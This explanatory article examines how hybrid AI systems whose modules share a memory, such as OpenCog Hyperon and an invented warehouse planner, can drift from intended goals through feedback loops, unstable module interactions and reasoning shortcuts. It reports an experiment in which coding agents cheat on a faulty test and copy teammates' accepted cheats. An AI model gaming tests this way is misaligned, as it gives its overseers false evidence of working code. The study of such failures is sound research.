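# Alignment failures in hybrid AI systems whose learning algorithms share a memory

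## What are these hybrid systems, and what do their parts share?

A hybrid AI system combines different kinds of learning or reasoning algorithms in one program. One family combines evolutionary search, logical inference and neural networks, and lets all three read from and write to a single store of knowledge. The most complete example is OpenCog Hyperon, a long-running project that aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's.

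An AI system is aligned to the extent that it pursues what its designers and users intended. Sharing a memory puts alignment at risk in ways that no single algorithm explains, because each component algorithm, or module, keeps changing the stored material that the others work from. The system's goals can change without anyone deciding that they should, which is called goal drift. Rewards can also go to a module that did nothing to earn them. This is a failure of credit assignment, which means working out how much each module contributed to a result. When a crate arrives broken or a plan turns out badly, the cause may lie several exchanges back, in a different module from the one that produced the plan.

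Nobody seems to have published a test of these failures in a complete system with all three kinds of module. Most of the evidence comes from simpler related systems, and how far it applies to a complete system depends on exactly what the parts share.

### Three modules in a warehouse

The example system, an invented warehouse planner, shows how the modules differ. It packs goods into crates, and its owner wants only that they arrive undamaged.

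The planner's neural module judges which goods are fragile. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, an algorithm feeds the network an example, such as a product's photograph and description, and compares the output with the correct answer. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, and adjusts the weight accordingly. After many thousands of examples, the outputs mostly match the correct answers. The planner's network gives each product a fragility score between 0 and 1 and writes it to the store as a label, such as "mug set, fragile, 0.92". The weights stay inside the module, and no single weight corresponds to "ceramic breaks".

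The logical inference module applies rules to the statements already in the store and adds its conclusions, so it learns by accumulating statements. One of the planner's rules is that nothing heavier than 2 kilograms may stand on an item whose fragility label exceeds 0.5. The module combines this rule with the mug set's label and the weight of a 9-kilogram toolbox, and concludes that the toolbox may not stand on the mug set. Some logics allow only the values true and false, while probabilistic logics attach a number to each conclusion, computed from the numbers on its premises.

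The search module uses evolution to write the packing programs, short procedures that pick the next item and a place for it. It starts with a batch of crude programs, scores each one, keeps the best, and makes new candidates by altering a piece of a kept program (mutation) or splicing pieces of two (crossover). It then scores the new batch and repeats the process for many rounds. The kept programs, which serve as parents for later ones, form the archive. Evolutionary search needs a score for each program but no theory of why the program works. In the planner, the score comes from the store and is one point for each item packed, minus five for each breach of a stacking statement.

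### One store, three objectives

Some notation makes the coupling exact. Let M be the contents of the shared store, and Mₜ its contents at step t. Each item in M, whether a fact, a rule, a program, a goal or a score, is an entry. For a module k, the read rₖ(M) is the set of entries that the module takes in, the write wₖ is the set of changes that it makes, and Jₖ is the module's own objective. When module k runs, the store moves on like this:

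Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ + wₖ(rₖ(Mₜ))

where the plus sign covers entries added, altered or removed. With n for neural, i for inference and s for search, the planner looks as follows.

| Module | Reads | Writes | Own objective J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural (n) | product photographs and descriptions | fragility labels | low error on labelled examples |
| Inference (i) | labels, weights of goods, stacking rules | statements about what may stand on what | conclusions that follow from the entries |
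| Search (s) | stacking statements, the scoring rule, the archive | packing programs and their scores | a high score |

Each objective in the last column stands in for only part of the owner's goal, delivery without damage. The goal itself is an entry in the store, next to the scoring rule. The table lists only what each module normally writes, but in the example system every module can change every entry.

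Suppose program A packs 40 items into a crate but violates three stacking statements, all about the mug set. It scores 40 − 15 = 25. Program B packs 36 items with no violations and scores 36, so the search keeps B. After further training, the neural module lowers the mug set's label from 0.92 to 0.30. The inference module then withdraws its statements about the mugs, which removes A's penalties, and A beats B by 40 to 36. The search algorithm has not changed, but its objective Jₛ now ranks the programs differently because it depends on M as well as on the program. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the mugs break, which the store does not record.

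Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used this arrangement in the 1970s to build Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program with separate modules for sounds, syllables, words and phrases. The modules communicated only by posting guesses on a shared data structure called the blackboard. A module could run whenever an entry appeared that it could extend or correct, and a scheduler chose which module ran next. A confident guess at a word could lead the program to re-examine an unclear sound. Other "blackboard systems" followed the same plan. Hearsay-II's modules were written by people and did not change, and its blackboard held guesses about a single utterance, so a wrong guess did little harm beyond that utterance. In the newer designs, the modules learn, and the shared store persists and also contains the programs.

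### OpenCog Hyperon

Unlike most software built around a database, Hyperon keeps programs in its store. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a ground-up redesign of the earlier OpenCog system, which descends from a 1990s project called Webmind. The paper is the designers' own account, much of it in the future tense, and they say it would be unfair to compare the abilities they hope Hyperon will have with what today's language models do. It is good evidence of what they intend the parts to share, but weak evidence of how the parts behave together.

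The store, called the AtomSpace, is a "metagraph", a network in which a link can join any number of items rather than just two, as in an ordinary graph. A link can also point to other links or to whole sub-networks. The AtomSpace can therefore represent a statement about a statement, such as "the supplier doubts that the mug set is fragile", as a link that points to another link. The project calls both nodes and links Atoms, and an Atom can carry numbers, such as its probability or importance. A trial version spread over five servers held 300 million Atoms, far more than any person could read.

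MeTTa is Hyperon's programming language, and a MeTTa program is itself part of the AtomSpace. The language's basic operation is pattern matching: a query is an expression with blanks, and the interpreter finds the entries that fit. If the AtomSpace holds (Sophia is a robot), a query for ($x is a robot) returns Sophia. General rules are entries too. If the AtomSpace holds (Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x)), a query for what follows from Socrates being human returns that Socrates is mortal. Function definitions are also entries, written as equations. To run a function, the interpreter finds an equation whose left side matches the call, replaces the call with the right side, and repeats until nothing more matches. A program can also query these equations as ordinary data and add or remove Atoms, so it "can completely rewrite its own code".

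The designers want this. Alexey Potapov, one of MeTTa's main developers, argues in the same document that the system cannot reason about its own code if that code is in a conventional language like Python, whereas any process that works on the store can inspect and revise rules and procedures written as Atoms. This openness can also cause problems, as an example from another contributor, Adam Vandervorst, shows. A developer had used the comma symbol to mean a pair. Later, the comma took on a special meaning in the pattern-matching operation, where it marked a query with several parts, and the developer's code broke. People made both changes, not learning algorithms, but the failures discussed later follow the same pattern, in which a change to a shared symbol makes sense for one user and causes problems for another.

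On top of the store and the language comes a set of modules. The project's default plan for them, called CogPrime, includes the following.

- Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) is the inference module. It draws uncertain conclusions from observations and from knowledge in text or mathematics. Its hardest problem, according to Goertzel and colleagues, is choosing which inference step to take next. They propose to let the system record which sequences of steps worked in which contexts, mine the records for patterns, and steer later reasoning by them.
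- MOSES is the evolutionary module. It breeds programs in separate subpopulations, each of which starts from one seed program and grows it step by step.
- Economic Attention Allocation (ECAN) decides what the other modules work on. Every Atom has a short-term and a long-term importance value, which ECAN treats as currencies. Importance flows between connected Atoms according to their part in actions that serve the system's current goals, so attention works as a form of credit. Atoms above a threshold make up the "attentional focus", from which other processes can draw their material.
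- Neural networks join through special spaces. A programmer can wrap a network in the AtomSpace's interface, so that a query goes to the network as if it were a store of Atoms. The plan is also for the system to learn mappings between Atoms and patterns of neural activity, for example between the Atom for "cat" and the neurons that respond to pictures of cats. Such mappings would supply the symbols' grounding, the link between a symbol and the things in the world it is meant to stand for.

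All of these processes take their input from the AtomSpace and store their results and unfinished work there. The AtomSpace also holds the system's goals. Programmers can supply the top-level goals, but the design also allows the system to create them, using ECAN together with its methods for forming new concepts. Goertzel and colleagues expect a combination of supplied and system-created goals to be appropriate. A Hyperon system built to this design could therefore have a top-level goal that no person wrote, produced by the same modules that label, infer and allocate attention for every other purpose.

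### Why share so much?

The modules share a memory, instead of keeping private memories and exchanging finished answers, because the designers want "cognitive synergy", in which different processes can get each other past bottlenecks. Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, tries to define this precisely in terms of getting stuck. A process is stuck when, from the system's present state, it finds no step that it can confidently rate as likely to bring the system significantly closer to its goals. Two processes have synergy to the extent that, across many situations and times, exactly one of them is stuck. They have none if they always get stuck together, because neither can help the other, or if neither ever gets stuck, because neither needs help.

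The help takes the form of a detour. Goertzel's illustration starts with a system that has concluded that Bob is nice and could go on to conclude that Bob is helpful. Logical inference might need a long and expensive chain of steps to get there. It may be cheaper to translate "Bob is nice" into a form that evolutionary learning can use, let evolution find the next conclusion, and translate the answer back. For a starting point x and a conclusion y, the detour pays when

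cost of x → y by A > cost of translating x for B + cost of x → y by B + cost of translating y back

Goertzel conjectures that this happens when the internal languages of A and B are partly alike. Two processes with nearly identical languages will tend to fail in the same places. If the languages have too little in common, B cannot interpret the work that A leaves behind.

OpenCog's processes share patterns, which are pieces of the graph with blanks in them. PLN extends a pattern by chaining inferences, MOSES by growing and varying a program, and a third process, pattern mining, by a method closer to brute force. When one of them stops finding useful extensions, another can continue extending the same pattern. ECAN's importance values can help a stalled process choose where to look next, and importance can also spread along the links that other processes add.

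Little of this is established. The paper offers definitions and conjectures, reports no measurements, and describes its own arguments about OpenCog as "hand-wavy". Methods with different weaknesses could plausibly compensate for one another, and the definition at least gives experimenters something to count. But it leaves a gap for alignment, because it measures progress towards the system's goals and assumes those goals stay fixed. Goertzel notes that the system may well revise its goals or create new ones, but doesn't pursue the point. Two modules could therefore score very well on synergy while helping each other towards a goal that nobody intended.

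This kind of synergy has a further consequence that is not in the paper. It requires access to intermediate results, because a module that received only finished and checked answers could not take over a half-built pattern. The access that lets MOSES rescue a stalled inference therefore also exposes MOSES to any errors in that inference before PLN or anyone else has had a chance to find them. A designer can reduce this exposure by sharing less, but doing so gives up some of the benefit of the shared store.

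### What runs today

Most of the architecture is still a plan. Hyperon's first alpha release, in late 2025, was mainly infrastructure. When Sandra (2025) asked on the project's forum what the alpha covered, the reply listed versions of the AtomSpace and several MeTTa interpreters. In the ASI Alliance's announcement of the release, Goertzel, who heads the alliance, also pointed to fast and scalable versions of the AtomSpace and MeTTa, and said that work on the framework remained.

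OmegaClaw, from 2026, is the first product of the Hyperon effort that ordinary users can talk to. Patrick Hammer, a researcher at Goertzel's organisation SingularityNET, wrote the initial version. A language model, a neural network trained to continue text, conducts the conversation and chooses actions such as searching the web or running commands on a computer. *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a guide from the partner company Fetch.ai, describes a control loop of about 200 lines of MeTTa and a memory with three tiers: working memory, long-term memory and an AtomSpace. The language model can pass questions to two logic engines for reasoning under uncertainty, PLN and Non-Axiomatic Logic.

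Under the guide's default settings, a memory query returns at most 20 items, and the language model receives the last 30,000 characters of the agent's history. Together these make up a good part of rₙ(M) in the notation above, and they cover only a small part of a store that keeps growing. The program also writes its settings to memory. At start-up, it adds each one to its own space as an equation, including the one that names the language model to call. That model runs at an outside provider, so the agent's loop does not adjust the model's weights. Experience changes OmegaClaw's memory and code instead.

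It is less clear how much symbolic reasoning OmegaClaw does, because its project leader, Goertzel, has given two different accounts. *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* describes "fairly sophisticated reasoning" over the agent's knowledge graphs, but *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* calls the use of symbolic reasoning "rather light". It says the system lacks sophisticated control over inference, creative formation of concepts, and a trained layer connecting the language model's internal activity to the AtomSpace. The second account deserves more weight because it is more specific and runs against Goertzel's interest in promoting the system. Evolutionary program learning and economic attention belong to a larger architecture named PRIMUS. The team proposes to add PRIMUS's mechanisms to OmegaClaw one at a time, testing each before keeping it.

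OmegaClaw is therefore a partial hybrid, with a neural part and a logical part that share a memory. It can provide evidence about how those two parts affect each other. Goertzel's post already includes some, describing an episode in which the agent audited its own beliefs and a colleague found errors that the audit had missed. OmegaClaw cannot yet show what happens when evolutionary search draws its scores from the same memory.

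Two more common kinds of system share other features with the example system. In language-model-driven program search, a language model writes variations on existing programs, an automatic scorer ranks them, and an archive of the best supplies the parents for the next round. In teams of language-model agents with shared memory, several agents read and add to the same notes. Program search has the evolutionary loop that OmegaClaw lacks, but its operators usually set the scorer from outside the system, whereas the example system computes its scores from labels and rules that other modules keep rewriting. Agents in a team do rewrite each other's working material, but they are all neural networks, often copies of the same one, so they are poor evidence about what happens when a label passes into a logical rule and from there into a program's score.

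## How can a system fail when each of its parts works?

When a crate of mugs arrives broken, one module may have done its job badly. A combination failure is harder to see because every module does its job, but the mugs still break because of what the modules read from one another. An engineer who can rerun the system can distinguish the two kinds of failure in three steps.

1. Run each module alone on a fixed copy of the store, where nothing changes except its own entries, and check that it meets its specification.
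2. Run all the modules together from the same starting point, and check that the system fails at its owner's goal.
3. Repeat the joint run, but stop one module from reading another's new entries, so that it works from the fixed copy instead. Check that the failure disappears and that the system still does the rest of its work.

A failure comes from the combination of parts if it passes all three checks. The last part of step 3 matters because a planner could avoid breaking anything by packing nothing.

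### Two broken crates

Suppose the owner of the warehouse planner wants better fragility labels and adds delivery records to the shared memory. For each crate, the search module records how the items were stacked and which ones broke. The neural module retrains every weekend on the past week's records, so a product's label becomes the share of its deliveries in which it broke.

In the first week the mug set's label is 0.92, and the inference module forbids placing toolboxes on top of the mugs. None of 100 mug sets break, so the label falls to 0 at the weekend. The inference module then withdraws its statements, the search module fits more into a crate by standing toolboxes on mugs, and 80 of the next 100 mug sets break. The label rises to 0.80, which keeps the mugs safe in the third week, but they break again in the fourth.

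This case passes the test. On any fixed set of records, the neural module's labels match the records, the inference module's conclusions follow from the labels, and the search module finds a high-scoring program, yet together the three modules break mugs every second week. If the neural module can no longer read the delivery records and uses only its original labelled examples, the label stays at 0.92, the mugs don't break, and crates still go out.

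Suppose the neural module labels a glass vase 0.10 because the supplier's photograph shows only a plain cardboard box. The search module puts a toolbox on the vase and it breaks. If the search module had used an older, hand-written label, the vase would have survived, so this case passes step 3, as the mugs do. But it fails step 1, because the neural module gets the vase wrong even when nothing else in the store moves. This is an ordinary fault in one module, and better training examples would fix it.

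The verdict depends on the specifications. If the neural module were required to predict how mugs fare *under a heavy load*, it would fail step 1 and be at fault. That requirement is a fair fix for the mugs, but whoever writes it must know in advance that the search module will keep heavy goods off anything with a high label, and must reconsider the specification whenever another module's behavior changes.

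The published experiment closest to this test uses teams of language-model agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty automatic test that only forbidden code could pass. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose file held only honest work. The honest file corresponds to the cut in step 3.

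The same experiments also contain an ordinary fault. In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated. The file was still empty, so restricting read access could not have prevented this. Vaid traced the cheating to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents given that sentence and an empty file cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents given an empty file without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

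When agents that had seen an accepted cheat got a new problem and an empty file in the same conversation, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had been empty. An engineer should therefore cut the link at the start of a run, because cutting it later doesn't remove what the module has already absorbed. These agents were all neural networks with fixed weights, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results show that a shared record can overturn what solo testing found, but not how often this happens when a logic engine and an evolutionary search read the record.

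### Learners that change each other's data

Guarantees that a learning module's output will settle on a good result usually require that the entries it reads stay the same or keep coming from the same source in the same proportions. In a shared store, this condition fails as soon as another module reacts to that output. The mug labels were accurate for the week that produced them, but they changed what happened afterwards and so became wrong.

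"Performative prediction" is the study of forecasts that change what they forecast. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses an example with the same structure as the mugs. The outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is above one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no prediction would stay the same after retraining.

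They also prove that a learner can escape the cycle by choosing at random among all its past versions. The result holds for any "no-regret" algorithm, meaning one whose average loss over time comes to match that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The mixture becomes stable, in that no single model would have fitted the resulting data better than the mixture did. The proof assumes nothing about how the world responds to predictions, and it extends to several learners at once.

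This kind of stability can be bad for the owner. If the neural module retrains on all past records instead of last week's, the mug label hovers around 0.5, close to the breakage rate in the pooled records, and no other fixed label would fit them better. When toolboxes are put on the mugs, 80% of the mugs break that week, and in careful weeks none do, so a pooled rate of 50% means toolboxes were on the mugs in five weeks out of eight. More mugs break with this steadier label than with the one that swung back and forth.

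*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, draws on experience with working systems at Google to describe "hidden feedback loops", in which two systems affect each other through the world. For example, one system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. Improving either changes what visitors click on, and so changes the other's data. The paper reports no measurements, but two of its other warnings apply directly to a shared store. It warns of "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. Every module can read the shared store, so any module may become one. The paper also warns that correcting an error can harm systems that have adapted to it. If the search module has adapted to labels that run 0.1 too low, repairing the labels overnight disrupts its programs.

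The mug records also stop including the evidence that would correct them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this field, describes a "sampling feedback loop", in which decisions based on a model shrink one group's share of later training data, sometimes until the group disappears. In the warehouse, mug sets under heavy loads disappear from the data after a careful week.

With several learners, the question is how much influence the group can bear. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, let each learner's data depend on the decisions of all of them, and derive a condition under which repeated retraining settles down:

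ρ = √( Σᵢ (βᵢγᵢ/α)² ) < 1

Here γᵢ measures how far learner i's data shift when the joint decisions shift, βᵢ measures how strongly its training responds to that shift, and α measures how strongly the training objectives pull the learners towards a single best answer. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from equilibrium by at most ρ. A single learner with a ratio βγ/α of 0.5 at least halves its distance every round. Five such learners together have ρ = √1.25, or about 1.12, so convergence is no longer guaranteed, though the learners may still settle.

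A system of working parts can fail because the parts never settle. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study learners that all predict one outcome and all influence it, as investment funds might move a price that each is trying to forecast. The learners converge if each adjusts slowly enough for the group's total influence. But at any fixed speed of adjustment, however slow, adding more learners can in some settings lead to chaos, in which tiny differences at the start make later behavior unpredictable. One learner with enough influence can also cause chaos, so the number of learners matters only through its effect on total influence.

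All of this theory is about statistical models that adjust numbers. Hybrid systems can also change in jumps, as when an inference module adds or withdraws a whole statement or a search swaps one program for another. These jumps break the smoothness assumptions behind Narang and colleagues' guarantee, so the theory's warnings carry over to hybrid systems better than its reassurances do.

### Two modules that each shrink the error

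No threshold or delivery record is needed for trouble. Let two numbers, x and y, measure how far the store is from its intended state in two respects, so that (0, 0) is perfect. The first module multiplies this pair by the matrix A₁ = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]], and the second by A₂ = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]. Written out:

- First module: x becomes 0.5x + 2y, and y becomes 0.5y.
- Second module: x becomes 0.5x, and y becomes 2x + 0.5y.

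Each module halves both errors but also adds some of one error to the other. A matrix's eigenvalues give its long-run growth factors when it is applied repeatedly. Both matrices have eigenvalues of 0.5, so either module running alone drives the errors to zero. Starting from errors of (1, 1), the two arrangements compare as follows.

| Steps | First module alone | Modules taking turns |
|---|---|---|
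| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (2.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (2.25, 0.25) | (1.25, 5.25) |
| 3 | (1.63, 0.13) | (11.13, 2.63) |
| 4 | (1.06, 0.06) | (5.56, 23.56) |

Even alone, the first module makes x worse before it makes it better. Given ten steps, it brings the pair down to about (0.04, 0.001). When the modules alternate, the second one takes over while x is still high and copies twice that error into y. A full cycle multiplies the pair by

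A₂A₁ = [[0.25, 1], [1, 4.25]]

whose larger eigenvalue is about 4.49. In the worst direction, where y is about 4.24 times x, every cycle multiplies the error by that factor.

The example passes the combination test, and cutting one link is enough to stop the error from growing. If the first module can no longer read y, its coefficient of 2 becomes 0. The second module still copies x into y, but nothing copies y back into x, so the larger eigenvalue of the cycle falls from 4.49 to 0.25 and the error dies away.

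Control engineers call a system like this a switched system. Liberzon (2023), in *Commutation relations and stability of switched systems*, notes that it is easy to construct unstable systems by switching between stable ones. For modules that act in discrete steps, the error vanishes under every possible order of steps if and only if the joint spectral radius, the worst long-run growth factor per step, is below 1 (*Stability Analysis of Switched Linear Systems with Neural Lyapunov Functions*, 2023). For these two matrices it is √4.49, or about 2.12.

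### A distance that every module reduces

Each module in the example steadily reduces its own measure of error. The first cuts |x| + 8|y| by at least a quarter at every step it takes, and the second does the same for 8|x| + |y|. The first measure gives y eight times the weight of x, and the second does the reverse, so a step that lowers one measure can raise the other. In the table, the first module's measure falls from 9 to 6.5 on its own turn, and then the second module's turn raises it to 43.25.

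If both modules reduce the same measure, this cannot happen. Write F₁ and F₂ for what the modules do to the store M, and let V(M) be a distance from the intended state. Suppose V(F₁(M)) ≤ 0.9 V(M) and V(F₂(M)) ≤ 0.8 V(M) for every M. Then

V(F₂(F₁(M))) ≤ 0.8 × V(F₁(M)) ≤ 0.8 × 0.9 × V(M) = 0.72 V(M)

and the argument works for any order and any number of modules. In the matrix example, replace both 2s by 0.5. Each module now shrinks the ordinary length √(x² + y²) to at most 81% of what it was, whichever goes first. The turning point is a carry-over of 0.75. Below it ordinary length serves as a common measure, and above it the alternating modules make the error grow.

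Control theorists call such a measure a common Lyapunov function. Liberzon explains that one must exist whenever a switched system is uniformly stable under every order of switching, but that there is no systematic way to find it. One easy case is when the modules are linear and commute, meaning that running them in either order gives the same result. Hyperon's designers cannot count on that case. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, Goertzel treats the actions of memory items on one another as a kind of multiplication and says it is usually noncommutative.

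Engineers can also restrict the connections between parts. *RNNs of RNNs* (Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine, 2021) assembled large neural networks from smaller ones, each designed so that the effect of its starting state fades exponentially fast. Connecting the networks in a one-way chain preserves this property, and so does balanced negative feedback, in which each network's effect on another is matched by an equal and opposite effect in return. Networks built this way did well on image-recognition tasks, so a system can still perform well under these restrictions. But all the parts were neural networks that ran continuously and simultaneously. The feedback rule does not guarantee stability when parts take large steps in turn. If one of the 2s in the matrix example becomes −2, the error still grows by a factor of about 3.48 per cycle.

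A common measure would be hard to define for modules as different as the warehouse planner's. It would have to put a wrong label, a missing stacking statement and a flawed program on one scale, so someone would have to decide how many points of label error are as bad as one misplaced toolbox. All the modules would also have to stop changing at the same state. The neural module stops when its labels match the records, and the search module stops when it finds no better score, but mugs may still arrive broken in either state.

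The problem is worse when a small change in one module causes a large jump in another. If the neural module moves a label from 0.51 to 0.49 when the true value is 0.45, it has reduced its error, but the change also removes a whole set of stacking statements and may lead the system to choose a much worse program. The correction counts as progress by the common measure only if it outweighs any harm that follows from it. A measure of the owner's actual goal must also include breakages, which the original store does not record. Designers can sometimes meet a weaker condition by accepting a module's changes only if the whole planner does no worse on a test. One proposal for keeping goals stable is to apply the same shrinking condition to the entries that hold goals.

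### Are separate modules safer?

There is a good case that hybrid systems are easier to check and change than a single network. In a hybrid system that plans how to pack goods, a person can read the rule about heavy goods, check the fragility labels on a thousand products, and replace the search module without retraining the network. None of that is possible with one large network that turns photographs directly into packing plans. Sculley and colleagues accept that strict boundaries in ordinary software make it easy to change one part in isolation. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists better cognitive architectures, built up from Bayesian models of human thought, as a route to "assurance", the ability to verify that a system works as intended.

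A module's guarantee has the form "if the inputs satisfy A, the outputs satisfy G", so verifying the modules verifies the whole system when someone also shows that each module's inputs will always satisfy its A. In a one-way pipeline, an engineer can do this by starting at the first module and working forward. In a loop, the reasoning becomes circular. The neural module's labels are good if the delivery records are representative, and the records are representative only if packing does not depend on the labels.

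A writable shared memory weakens the interfaces between modules. In Goertzel's formal model, an active item in memory can delete, create or activate other items, so a module's real interface is the entire memory, not just the few entries its designer had in mind. The memory may also hold the specification. An engineer can prove that the search module finds the highest-scoring program, but if the scoring rule is stored in the shared memory, other modules can change it, and the proof then holds for a score that nobody chose. Sculley and colleagues call this kind of entanglement "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

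They suggest using versioned copies to deal with unstable inputs. The search module would keep using last month's labels until someone had checked the new ones, and a person who saw the mug set fall from 0.92 to 0 in a weekend would probably ask why. This restores much of the interface, but it leaves the module with stale labels and requires maintaining several versions. It also loses some of the cognitive synergy that the designers wanted from sharing.

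Even when the interfaces between modules leak, a modular system makes it easier to test how one module influences another. An engineer can use a single access rule to withhold the delivery records from the neural module and see what happens to the mugs. The same method can be used to audit a running system. In one large trained network, the records' influence would be spread across the weights, with no obvious place to block it.

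## How can shared knowledge go wrong while the logic stays valid?

Valid inference guarantees true conclusions only when the premises are true. Two faults in the premises can go undetected even when the logic engine makes no mistakes. A symbol such as "fragile" may not correctly identify the goods that break. Two entries that support the same claim may also come from a single observation, which leaves the system overconfident. Both faults occur even in systems that share very little, but a shared store spreads them because other modules build on an entry without information about how it was produced.

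### A concept that fits every rule

Most of the evidence on wrong symbols comes from neuro-symbolic predictors, which have two of the three modules. A neural network identifies the concepts in an input, such as a photograph, and a logic layer applies fixed rules to those concepts to produce an answer. Developers usually train the network on the final answers alone, because labelling every concept in every picture is expensive. The network can then learn concepts that don't match their names but still lead to the right answers, which is called a "reasoning shortcut".

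Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a self-driving car whose rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If its network reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, the car will still stop every time it should. More training data of the same kind won't expose the mistake, because the correct and mistaken labels lead to the same action on every image.

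A smaller example from *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) shows where such mistakes come from. Four images show the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the network must assign each image a different one of these digits. The only other constraints are that the first and last images sum to 3 and that the middle two do as well. The intended reading is (0, 1, 2, 3), but a network that swaps 1 and 2 reads (0, 2, 1, 3), which also satisfies the constraints. The first image can take any of the four digits, which fixes the last image and leaves two possible orders for the middle pair. That makes 4 × 2 = 8 valid readings, and the seven unintended ones are shortcuts.

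The seven shortcuts reflect a symmetry in the constraints. The constraints depend only on which digits add up to 3, so any renaming that keeps 0 paired with 3, and 1 with 2, satisfies them. Labels break this symmetry. If the second image is labeled as a 1, the third must be a 2, and only the order of 0 and 3 remains open. A second label settles that order. One label cannot be enough, because it has only four possible values and there are eight candidate renamings to tell apart.

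Testing whether any two concepts can trade places doesn't catch every shortcut. Takemura and colleagues prove that if the intended reading is the only solution, no such swap can produce another one. But passing this test doesn't guarantee a unique solution. Suppose three images must each show one more than the image before, with 0 following 2. The readings (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all fit, but swapping two digits never turns one into another, so an engineer who tested every pair of concepts would find nothing wrong.

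### When is the intended meaning the only solution?

Marconato and colleagues give a general account. Let g be the true concepts in an input, and let β(g) be the answer that the rules give for them. Let α be the network's renaming, so that it reports α(g) where it should report g. Then α is a shortcut if it changes at least one concept and

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The number of shortcuts is the number of renamings the network could learn that also pass this test, minus one for the correct reading. Designers can lower the count by tightening the rules, adding new combinations of concepts to the data, changing the training objective, or restricting what the network can learn.

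For example, suppose a system reads two handwritten bits and must answer whether they differ. It can read each of the four possible pairs as itself or as the other pair with the same answer, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways of reading the pairs always give the right answer. Only one of them reads every bit correctly, and the other 15 are shortcuts. If the same network must read each image separately, the only shortcut left is to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. If the system must instead give the sum of the bits, that shortcut fails too, because it would read two zeros as two ones and answer 2 instead of 0.

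The number of valid renamings grows very quickly when many combinations lead to the same answer, because M such combinations multiply the number by M to the power M. In a version of the driving task with three yes-or-no concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian), seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", so an unrestricted network has 7⁷ = 823,543 renamings that always give the right answer.

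If the count of shortcuts is zero, any network that fits the answers perfectly, given unlimited data, has learned the intended concepts. This result assumes that each input determines its concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that the logic layer never rewards the network for hedging between readings that imply different answers. Common forms of probabilistic logic meet the last condition.

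Takemura and colleagues show that checking for a zero count is coNP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. In practice, their solver took about half a second on the largest of eight benchmark tasks, which had 21 concepts. Removing shortcuts was harder. They fixed the meaning of one concept at a time, and one of two driving tasks became free of shortcuts only after they had fixed all 21, which amounts to telling the system what every concept means. The other still had shortcuts after 100 rounds of repair. They gave the solver only a handful of artificial examples for these tasks, so a full training set would probably leave fewer shortcuts.

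### What the remedies achieve and cost

A few labelled examples can greatly improve how well a network recognises concepts. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) make the network compare each input with a "prototype" of each concept, the average of its internal representations of a few labelled examples. Both the rules and the resemblance to the prototypes guide training. With one labelled example per concept, a standard system's score for recognising concepts rose from 4% to 96% on a digit task and from 25% to 94% on a task with geometric patterns. The method requires concepts to form distinct clusters in these representations. Marconato and colleagues also report that neither prototypes nor direct labelling of concepts has removed every shortcut from the main driving benchmark.

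Adding rules can also help, but the result depends on how the network receives them. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) trained several systems to read the digits 0 to 4 from sums alone. The first four sums, 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4, leave the digits 2, 3 and 4 ambiguous. The fifth was 0+2, and the last two were 0+3 and 0+4. The table gives the share of digits that each system read correctly.

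| System | How it applies the rules | 4 sums | 5 sums | 7 sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takemura and Inoue's method | as a matrix, with one number per logical statement | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
| NeurASP | with a solver that lists the valid combinations | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| Semantic Loss | as a penalty for breaking rules | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | as degrees of truth | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
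| DeepProbLog | as probabilistic logic | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

A system that reads 0 and 1 correctly and gets everything else wrong would score about 41%, so the two best systems had probably learned a shortcut from the first four sums. The fifth sum, 0+2, removes the ambiguity because it determines the 2, and the earlier sums then determine the 3 and the 4. Most systems still did badly, so a unique solution does not guarantee that training will find it. DeepProbLog's 0.2% should be read with some caution, because blind guessing would score much higher and the set-up may partly explain the result.

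Takemura and Inoue also tested for a shortcut in which a system satisfies a rule by never triggering it. They removed every label for the digit 6 and instead gave the systems the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. Semantic Loss satisfied the rule by never classifying an upturned 6 as a 9, and it recognised no 6s. NeurASP, which had done well on the sums, recognised none either. The matrix method recognised 92.3% of them, but only 42.4% on a second set of handwriting.

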